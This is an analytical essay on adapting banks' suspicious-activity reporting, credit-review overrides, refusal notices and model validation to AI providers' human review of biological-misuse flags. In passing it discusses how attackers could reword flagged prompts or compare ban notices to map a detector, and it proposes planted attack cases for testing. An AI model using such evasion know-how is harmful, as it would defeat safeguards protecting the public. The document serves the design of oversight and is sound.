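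The officer's authority depends partly on the threat of punishment. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). No examiner inspects an AI provider's review team the way regulators inspect a bank's, so a provider could appoint an officer and then ignore them. Regular reports from the officer to the board would help. Banks make an exception to such reporting when the suspect is a senior insider, such as the bank's president, who must not learn of the report. A provider would need the same exception, since its employees can misuse models too.

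Written reasons for closing a case are more contested. The FFIEC manual recommends recording why a bank filed a report or decided not to. But in October 2025 FinCEN and the regulators stated that banks have no duty to document a decision not to file, and that a "short, concise statement" will usually be enough if they choose to. Hurley, a Treasury under secretary, had acknowledged complaints about an "increasingly onerous level of documentation", according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. FFIEC has since added a notice that it will update the manual, but its examination procedures still include checking how banks document these decisions.

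An AI provider should keep the older practice of recording why it cleared each case. The 19 banks in the 2018 survey dismissed about 15 million alerts in a year, so even two minutes of writing on each would have taken about 500,000 hours. The provider in the constructed example clears only about 190 cases a week, and the 45 minutes allowed for each already include writing the decision. Clearing an attacker may also be the worst mistake its reviewers can make. The provider can still follow FinCEN's advice on length by writing a sentence or two for a routine vaccine project and a fuller explanation for a difficult case.

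The banks' deadlines are too long for reviewing flags of biological misuse. A bank usually reports transactions that have already happened, and investigators can still use the records a month later. An attacker who needs two months of help could finish before a bank-style deadline expired, as the 65 days in the bakery example show. A provider should therefore set its deadline in days, counted from when the flag arrives. The banks' duty to telephone in an emergency transfers unchanged.

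In 2000 FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Over time, people came to treat this as a requirement to review every reported customer again, and in 2025 FinCEN had to explain that it wasn't one. A provider that schedules second reviews should do so mainly for users whose intent the reviewer couldn't determine. Otherwise the team will spend much of its time rereading harmless accounts.

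### Testing just below the threshold

Banks are supposed to check whether their alert thresholds are set correctly. For example, FFIEC notes that a filter that flags only cash activity above $10,000 a day would miss customers who deliberately stay just under the limit. The volume of alerts also "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels", according to FFIEC's procedures. AI providers should adopt the same rule.

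In a typical test, a bank temporarily lowers the threshold and investigates a sample of what it would have missed. Suppose a rule flags weekly cash deposits above $20,000. The bank picks 300 accounts with deposits between $15,000 and $20,000, and investigators review them as if they were real alerts. If they find 12 of the 300 (4%) worth reporting, accounts just below the threshold are as likely to merit a report as the average alert in the 2018 survey, and the threshold is probably too high. If they find none, the bank is missing little suspicious activity at the current threshold.

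The same test is much less useful for biological misuse. In the constructed example, lowering the second-stage threshold from its usual setting to the most permissive one adds about 300 harmless accounts and 0.6 harmful ones a week. Reading a week's additions would take 225 hours, with about an even chance that none was harmful. A provider that found no harmful accounts therefore still wouldn't know whether its usual threshold was well set.

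Banks get a clearer result when they test thresholds partly because they count suspicious accounts rather than proven crimes. A provider could count the accounts that a reviewer would have wanted to restrict or question. This would give it enough results to compare thresholds, but if reviewers are too suspicious of virologists, the test will favour a threshold that flags more virologists. The provider should therefore also plant simulated attacks that score just below the threshold.

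### What the company may tell the customer

A bank may not tell a customer that it has reported them, because a warning could help a suspect escape investigation or endanger the employee who filed the report. Banks were unsure how much else they could say. In September 2026, FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* clarified that the secrecy covers the existence of a report but not the facts behind it. A bank can ask a customer where cash came from, or tell them that it is closing their account because of suspected fraud.

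Secrecy is meant to protect a possible police investigation, but most flags for biological misuse never lead to one. A provider that hasn't referred a user to the police can explain the ban and ask about the project. After a referral, it should keep the referral secret and ask the police before questioning the user, because the questions could alert an attacker.

A provider could also reveal a referral by accident. If it explained every ban except those of users it had referred to the police, a user who got no explanation could guess that they had been referred. Banks avoid this because they can't disclose whether they filed a report, even when they didn't. A provider can avoid it by sending similar notices to all banned users, whether or not it has contacted the police.

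### Legal protection and over-reporting

US law protects a bank and its employees from civil lawsuits over a suspicious activity report, even if they filed it voluntarily. Without this protection, a bakery owner might sue the bank for reporting innocent deposits. The FFIEC also tells examiners not to criticise a bank that followed its procedures and decided against filing, unless the failure to file is significant or there is evidence of bad faith.

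AI providers have narrower protection. The Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, lets the companies it covers give messages to the government if they believe in good faith that a life-threatening emergency requires immediate disclosure. How far the law covers chatbots is unclear, and a weapons project two months from completion may not count as an emergency. The rules for child abuse material are clearer. US law requires providers to report it to NCMEC and limits their liability. A similar arrangement for biology would need a designated agency to receive the reports.

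Protection alone would encourage companies to report too much. Suppose a suspicious activity report costs a bank $100 in staff time, and failing to file one could bring a fine of $1 million. Reporting is cheaper whenever the chance of the fine exceeds one in 10,000. The bank faces no penalty for troubling an innocent customer or wasting an investigator's time, so it files even when it has little suspicion.

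US politicians and regulators are now trying to reduce the number of low-value reports. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) urged FinCEN to specify which reports it doesn't need and to tailor the reporting duty for kinds of transaction that rarely lead to law enforcement action. A Senate bill would raise one reporting threshold from $5,000 to $10,000 (ABA Banking Journal, *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds*, 2025). FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, said in July 2026 that the Treasury might raise the thresholds (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026).

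The main reform doesn't include that change. The rule FinCEN (2026) proposed in April would let banks move resources from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. Once a bank had properly set up its programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures to carry it out. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, and neither was final when Morrison Foerster reviewed them in late October. A further FinCEN proposal, from 17 November, concerns only how banks identify the owners of their business customers, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

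Over-reporting would do more damage in biology than in finance. If the provider in the constructed example referred all 208 weekly cases to the police, it would make about 10,800 referrals a year. At ten hours each, these would occupy about 60 officers, and 96% of the people investigated would be harmless. If the provider referred only the cases that two independent readers had confirmed, it would make about 290 referrals a year, which would occupy fewer than two officers, and about nine in ten would be real cases. This stricter rule would also miss about three of the eight real cases in the queue each week, so the provider would still need to restrict doubtful accounts itself.

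Legislators could give AI providers the legal protection that banks have when they report suspicious activity, without recreating the banks' incentive to over-report. They could protect a referral only if a named person had read the conversations and written down the reasons for referring them, and give the same protection to a careful decision not to refer.

### Accounts closed by mistake

FFIEC expects banks to have criteria for closing an account after repeated reports. But several reports may come from one innocent habit. If a bakery's customers mostly pay in cash, software may flag the owner every few months. By the fifth report she looks like a persistent offender, though nobody has learned anything new about her. A virologist who works on the same dangerous pathogen all year could build up a similar record.

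Closing such an account can also save the company money. If a bank earns $300 a year from the bakery and spends $400 investigating its alerts, it saves money by closing an innocent customer's account. In the constructed example, one 45-minute review costs $75, nearly four months of a $20 subscription. A provider that considered only costs would ban any subscriber who needed a review every month. A better policy would be to offer vetting for trusted access to users whom reviewers have already cleared twice.

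Unexplained account closures have become a political dispute in the US, where critics accuse banks of "debanking" people for their political or religious views. President Trump issued an executive order on fair banking in August 2025, and in 2026 several regulators barred themselves from encouraging banks to close accounts because of such views. National Law Review's *FinCEN Clarifies That Banks May Discuss Fraud and Account Closures* links this dispute to the September statement on secrecy. A customer who gets no explanation has little reason to believe a closure was fair, though the complaints don't show how many closures were mistaken.

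The police sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspicious account open so that they can watch it. The FFIEC advises banks to ask for the request in writing, with its purpose and duration, and leaves the decision to the bank. An AI provider could agree to such a request only if it blocked further help with biology, because otherwise its model would be assisting the project that the police were watching.

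### Sharing between companies

A US law known as section 314(b) lets registered financial institutions share information about suspected money laundering or terrorism. In fiscal year 2024, about 6,100 institutions were registered and 48,223 suspicious activity reports mentioned such sharing, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025). In fiscal year 2025, more than 7,200 were registered and over 65,480 reports mentioned sharing, which was still only about 1.4% of all reports.

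Banks have wanted clearer rules on what they may share. Pape (2026) reported in *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* that FinCEN issued a clarification on sharing fraud data in June 2026, and that the Bank Policy Institute welcomed it but wants Congress to write the protection into law. AI companies already exchange some findings, but section 314(b) doesn't protect them because it was written for financial institutions.

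Sharing information about flagged users could help AI providers catch someone who asks one company about growing a pathogen and another about spreading it. Banks verify their customers' identities, so two banks can usually tell that they are discussing the same person, but two AI companies may have different email addresses for one user. Matching payment cards could help, but a reseller's card would link unrelated customers.

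Sharing names also spreads mistakes. A single reader in the constructed example wrongly confirms 10 harmless users a week. If three other companies banned the same people without checking, there would be 40 wrongful bans a week instead of 10, and a virologist among them would have no other major model to use. Companies can exchange descriptions of jailbreaks more freely, because these needn't identify anyone.

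When another provider shares a user's name, the company that receives it should therefore only open a case, and should read that user's conversations on its own service before acting. Banks treat police inquiries similarly. Under the FFIEC manual, a grand jury subpoena about a customer should prompt the bank to review the account, but doesn't by itself require a suspicious activity report.

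## Which practices of credit review transfer

Lenders also use an automated score to help decide what to do about a person. They usually find out later whether they were right to lend, because a borrower either repays or defaults. US regulators have described in detail how lenders should combine the score with human judgement. Their rules don't apply to AI providers monitoring their own users, but providers could copy some of the practices.

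### Score bands

A credit score ranks applicants by risk, using information such as past repayments and current debts. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, describes lenders' use of these scores in *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process*, a 2007 chapter of its manual for examiners. Some lenders have software approve applications in one range of scores and refuse those in another. An underwriter, an employee who assesses applications, can decide the cases in between.

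Suppose a lender earns $400 when a borrower repays and loses $3,000 when one defaults. Having an underwriter review an application costs $50. The underwriter catches 60% of future defaulters and wrongly refuses 10% of applicants who would repay. The table shows the expected profit per applicant.

| Chance of default | Approve automatically | Send to an underwriter | Refuse automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
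| 2% | $332 | $279 | $0 |
| 12% | −$8 | $123 | $0 |
| 30% | −$620 | −$158 | $0 |

Review is the best choice when the chance of default is between about 5% and 20%. Below 5%, so few applicants would default that review would cost more than it saved. Above 20%, the profit on the applicants approved after review would no longer cover the cost of reviewing every applicant.

A shortage of underwriters can narrow the band further. If 300 applicants a month are spread evenly across it and the underwriters can review only 200, the lender should cut it from both ends, to about 7–17%. Review adds the most near the middle, where approving and refusing automatically are about equally good.

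An AI provider can let software close the lowest-scoring cases, as a second-stage classifier already does. It shouldn't ban the highest-scoring users automatically, the way lenders refuse the riskiest applicants. Suppose a wrongful ban costs a researcher $2,000 in lost work, and a $75 review would reliably prevent it. Reviewing every account in the top band is then worthwhile unless the provider knows that at least about 96% of them involve real misuse.

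A lender can check a claim like that against repayments. In *Scoring and Modeling*, another chapter of the manual, the FDIC gives the example of a score at which a standard chart predicts one bad account in 20 but the bank sees five. The bank then recalibrates by correcting the probability it attaches to each score. The provider in the constructed example would need years to check its top band, because it has only about eight real cases a week.

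Some lenders use two scores and look for extra profit among applicants who pass one and fail the other. A provider could similarly score what a user asks separately from how the account behaves, for instance whether the user keeps rewording refused questions. A virologist's questions would often score as high risk and the account's behavior as low risk. Lenders use the losses on each combination of scores to decide which combinations to approve, and a provider would have to use planted cases instead.

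AI providers can use credit review's score bands with some changes. Software can close the lowest-scoring cases and temporarily restrict the highest-scoring accounts, but a person should read the highest-scoring cases first.

### Overrides

When an underwriter approves an applicant who scores below the cut-off, the FDIC calls it a low-side override. Refusing an applicant who scores above the cut-off is a high-side override. If 600 of 1,000 applicants score above the cut-off and underwriters refuse 30 of them, the high-side rate is 5%. If they approve 40 of the 400 who score below it, the low-side rate is 10%.

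The FDIC distinguishes three reasons for overrides. The underwriter may have learned something the score didn't include, management may have a special rule for that type of application, or someone may simply have trusted their own judgement. Lenders often keep a code on the loan for each exception so they can later compare how the exceptions performed.

Suppose 8% of loans just above the cut-off default. Underwriters also approved some loans below the cut-off. Of the 200 they approved because of new information, 7% default, and of the 200 they approved on intuition, 20% default. The lender should allow overrides based on new information and stop those based on intuition.

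Judging individual underwriters takes more data. An underwriter who made 20 of these loans, each with an 8% chance of default, would see three or more defaults about one time in five. Managers who ranked staff on those results would often punish bad luck. The comparison also covers only low-side overrides, because a lender can't see whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Regulators also want limits on who may make exceptions. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, describes approval limits for individuals and committees in its handbook booklet *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management*. It tells examiners to watch for policies that give loan officers too much discretion, such as one that requires a "reasonable" operating history without defining it. Telling biology reviewers to look for a "credible institution" has the same defect.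 The provider could instead list the evidence that counts, such as a work email address and a named laboratory that confirms the project.

The OCC also warns that paying loan officers only for loan volume can lead them to take unjustified risks. For the same reason, a provider shouldn't pay reviewers by the number of cases they close.

Limiting the number of overrides would do harm in reviews of biological misuse flags. The FDIC compares a high volume of overrides to having no cut-off score. An undated answer on BankersOnline, a trade website, reports a rumour that examiners looked for possible discrimination when a lender overrode more than 10% of scores, though no written procedure contained that figure. Suppose software recommended restricting all 208 users in the constructed weekly queue. Under a 10% limit, reviewers could clear only about 20 of them and would have to restrict at least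 180 harmless users.

Very few overrides can also be a warning sign, for example when reviewers confirm nearly every flag. The FDIC notes that a lender with no policy exceptions may have a policy so vague that no loan counts as an exception.

The concern about discrimination carries over. Reviewers may trust a scientist at a famous university more readily than one at an unfamiliar institute who asks the same question. A provider could test this by planting pairs of cases that differ only in the institution and giving the two versions to different reviewers.

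#### Does discretion improve decisions?

The FDIC believes well-designed models are usually more reliable than subjective judgement, but its manual gives no figures comparing the two. A lender could measure the difference by randomly selecting half the applicants in the middle band and deciding their applications by score alone.

Suppose each half has 1,000 applicants, with the profits and losses used above. Using the score alone, the lender approves 500 applicants, of whom 50 default, and makes $30,000. With underwriters, it approves 450, of whom 36 default, and makes $57,600 before paying for the reviews. Reviewing 1,000 applications costs $50,000, which leaves $7,600, so the lender earns less with the underwriters even though they make better decisions.

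In a fraud experiment, Alves and colleagues found that adding analysts cut the cost of mistakes, but the analysts were simulated. The experiment therefore can't show whether real loan officers improve on a score, let alone whether biology reviewers do. A provider would have to run the lender's test on planted cases, because running it on real ones would mean letting software ban people without human review.

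Override records transfer almost unchanged. A provider should record the reason for each override and look for patterns by reviewer, but it shouldn't limit how many flags reviewers can reject. Lenders judge overrides by later outcomes, but a provider can't do this for most of its overrides, so it will need second readings and planted cases.

### Reasons for refusal

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. The text of the rule, as quoted in a forum post on BankersOnline, does not allow the lender to say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

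Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives for denying credit must be the ones it actually relied on, and it can't leave out a principal one. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The CFPB thinks listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

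One accepted method compares the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose the applicant scores 10 points for credit history against their average of 30, 25 for existing debt against 35, and 20 for length of residence against 22. The lender would list credit history first and debt second, because those scores fall furthest below the average.

If software scores a credit application in the middle band and an underwriter then refuses it, the reasons given to the applicant must come from both the score and the underwriter's assessment. An AI provider that bans a user after human review should likewise give reasons from both the detector's flag and the reviewer's assessment. A notice that gave only the reviewer's reasons would hide any detector error that had influenced the reviewer.

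#### What still stands

On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). The CFPB's list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, includes two circulars on refusal notices. In one, from 2022, the CFPB had said that lenders using complex algorithms, including AI, must still give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault.

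The withdrawal removed the CFPB's explanation of the duty, but Regulation B and its commentary still require lenders to give the actual reasons for a refusal and make no exception for complicated models. The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, lists changes on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, but none on refusal notices.

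The law is less clear for people who already have an account, which is the situation closest to a chatbot ban. The CFPB also withdrew a 2022 opinion that the Act protects existing borrowers as well as new applicants. On The Consumer Finance Podcast's *Regulatory Rollback*, the lawyer Chris Willis pointed out that the CFPB hadn't said whether it now believes the Act protects existing borrowers. Borrowers can sue under the Act themselves, so courts may have to decide.

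#### Reasons that help an attacker

A provider has a better reason than a lender to withhold details about why it made a decision. An attacker who learns which sentence triggered the detector can rewrite it and remain just as dangerous, whereas a loan applicant who learns that they have too much debt can become a safer borrower by paying some of it off.

| Notice to a banned user | What a virologist can do with it | What an attacker learns |
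|---|---|---|
| "You broke our usage policy" | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| "You asked about altering a virus, and we couldn't confirm your laboratory" | Explain the project and prove where they work | Which topic drew attention |
| "Your message of 3 March scored 0.81, and our threshold is 0.70" | Little more than with the second notice | Which message to change, and how far it was over the limit |

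The second notice is the best compromise. As under the credit rule, it names a factor without explaining how much that factor counted. The provider could choose the reason from a fixed list, so that an attacker with several accounts couldn't map the detector by comparing differently worded notices.

How much the notice reveals to an attacker also depends on how the provider found the case. If a classifier visibly blocked an answer, the attacker already knows which question failed, so naming the conversation reveals little. If offline monitoring found one worrying conversation among 200, naming it would reveal which of the attacker's methods had failed, so the notice should give only the topic and approximate period. The provider could show the details to an independent reviewer or, if the user agrees, to the biosafety officer at the user's institution.

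Sometimes the provider can ask for information instead of refusing. A lender that receives an incomplete application can tell the applicant what is missing and set a deadline. It can't cite incompleteness as its reason for refusing if it already had enough information to decide. A provider could keep a restriction in place and give the user two weeks to prove where they work. It shouldn't ask for documents when it has already decided on a ban.

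The duty to disclose every principal reason would also apply to bans with more than one cause. Anthropic cited its regional restrictions when it banned the venom and toxin researchers. If a provider would have left an account open if not for concerns about biology, the notice should mention those concerns as well as the user's location.

The practice of giving reasons for a refusal transfers with changes. A provider should give true and specific reasons, but not in enough detail to help someone evade the detector.

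### Independent validation

Before a bank relies on a scoring model, someone who didn't build it should check that it works. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC set out how banks should do this in guidance known as SR 11-7, which the FDIC adopted in 2017. All three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2.

The new guidance keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", in which objective experts look for a model's faults. They need to understand the model, be independent enough to criticise it and have enough standing in the company to get it changed. An AI provider's validator would lack that standing if the engineers could ignore the findings and launch anyway.

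The guidance sets no enforceable standards and is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative AI, so it probably wouldn't cover software like Anthropic's biology classifiers, which are language models, even at a bank.

The OCC announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon request information about banks' use of AI. The request was still only planned on 9 July, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, in which it told banks to review the performance of overrides. The FDIC's 2007 manual contains the same instruction.

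Under SR 26-2, the validator examines a model's design and assumptions, compares its predictions with what happened, and keeps monitoring it as conditions change.

A provider can copy the first part directly. The validator might ask whether a detector reacts to the names of pathogens or to what the user wants to do with them. The agencies also advise banks to consider risks that several models share because they rely on the same data or assumptions. If a provider's second-stage classifier and case summaries come from the same underlying model, the validator should test whether they make the same mistakes.

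Comparing predictions with outcomes is much harder. According to the FDIC, a typical sample for building a credit model has at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. A single reader in the constructed example confirms about 6.4 real cases a week, so the provider would need three years to collect 1,000, and by then it would have replaced the detector, probably several times.

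Lenders also have to wait for borrowers to default, so in the meantime they partly check a model by comparing it with another source or method, which the FDIC calls benchmarking. A provider could run a separately built detector over 10,000 accounts and have experts read the accounts on which the two detectors disagree. The FDIC notes that a difference doesn't prove that the model is wrong. The detectors may also agree on an account because both missed the same attack.

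The FDIC also warns that a model may perform badly on people unlike those it was built for. A provider should therefore measure a biology detector's false positive rate separately for virologists, perhaps by having experts read the conversations of vetted scientists who consent.

When a bank needs a model before validation is finished, the agencies suggest telling users about the model's limits and restricting how the bank uses it. Similarly, a provider facing a new jailbreak could let an untested detector block answers but not open cases. It could also run the new detector alongside the old one without acting on the new one's flags, to learn whether it would, for example, triple the queue before reviewers had to handle the extra cases.

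Independent validation transfers, but validators have to use red-team attacks and planted cases in place of most real outcomes. The bank guidance is voluntary and does not cover generative AI, so a provider that copied it would still have to choose its own standards.

### Learning from the people refused

Lenders face the same selective labels problem as fraud teams, because they see repayments only on the loans they make. If a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 default, it knows that 5% of its borrowers defaulted, but not how many of the 300 people it rejected would have.

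Retraining a credit model only on people who received loans can make its predictions less accurate. Suppose underwriters approve people with no credit history only when they know the family is wealthy. Nearly all of these borrowers repay, so the new model counts having no credit history in an applicant's favor.

Lenders often try to correct this by estimating how the refused applicants would have behaved, which the FDIC calls reject inferencing. They might assume that refused applicants default at three times the rate of approved ones with similar scores. The estimate depends on that assumption, which the lender can't check from its own loans. Credit bureau records can help, because they may show whether a refused applicant repaid a loan from another lender.

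Lending to a small random share of refused applicants gives better evidence. Suppose the lender would normally refuse 300 applicants a month but lends to a random 5% of them, and 30% of those borrowers default. With the profits and losses used earlier, those 15 loans cost about $9,300 a month. After a year, the lender would know the default rate among refused applicants to within about seven percentage points. When retraining its model, it would count each of these borrowers 20 times, because each represents 20 refused applicants.

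The FDIC considers it too costly, and potentially harmful, for a bank to make loans it would otherwise refuse just to improve a model. Lending to only a small random sample of these applicants limits the cost, and smaller loans would limit it further. The lender could even recover the cost if it found that applicants just below the cut-off were profitable.

Another method compares underwriters who are randomly assigned similar pools of applicants. If one approves 800 of 1,000 and sees 48 defaults, and the other approves 700 of 1,000 and sees 28, the extra 100 approvals account for 20 defaults. That suggests a default rate of about 20% among applicants whom only the lenient underwriter would approve. This estimate assumes that the lenient underwriter would also approve nearly everyone the strict one does.

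#### Why the corrections mostly fail

An AI provider seldom learns whether a user it cleared or banned meant harm, and it can't responsibly copy lenders' random loans to find out. In the constructed example, a single reader correctly confirms about 333 attackers a year. Giving a random 5% of them full access would help about 17 people who wanted to do serious harm.

A safer experiment would keep dangerous answers blocked. In the less serious confirmed cases, the provider could randomly assign users to either a ban or a restriction on biology alone, then observe the restricted users. Some would prove where they worked, and others might try new pretexts. But an attacker who left would look the same as a scientist who had lost patience, so the experiment would mostly help identify harmless users.

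Comparing strict and lenient reviewers has a similar limit. Suppose a strict reviewer bans 20 more users per 1,000 cases than a lenient one, and 15 more of the strict reviewer's bans are overturned on appeal. Most of the extra bans were probably wrong, but the provider still wouldn't know whether the lenient reviewer had cleared any attackers.

Assuming that every banned user was an attacker would be a particularly harmful form of reject inference. When only one reviewer confirms a flag, the user is usually harmless, and many of these users are probably biologists. A detector retrained on all of these cases would learn to flag more biologists, and reviewers would then see more of them. The provider should train only on cases that two reviewers independently confirmed, and leave out those where the reviewer couldn't tell whether the user was an attacker.

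The corrections lenders use for selective labels therefore transfer only partly. They can help a provider find harmless users it has wrongly restricted, but they can't show how many attackers it has missed. The provider has to rely on planted attacks and, to a lesser extent, random samples of unflagged accounts to estimate that.
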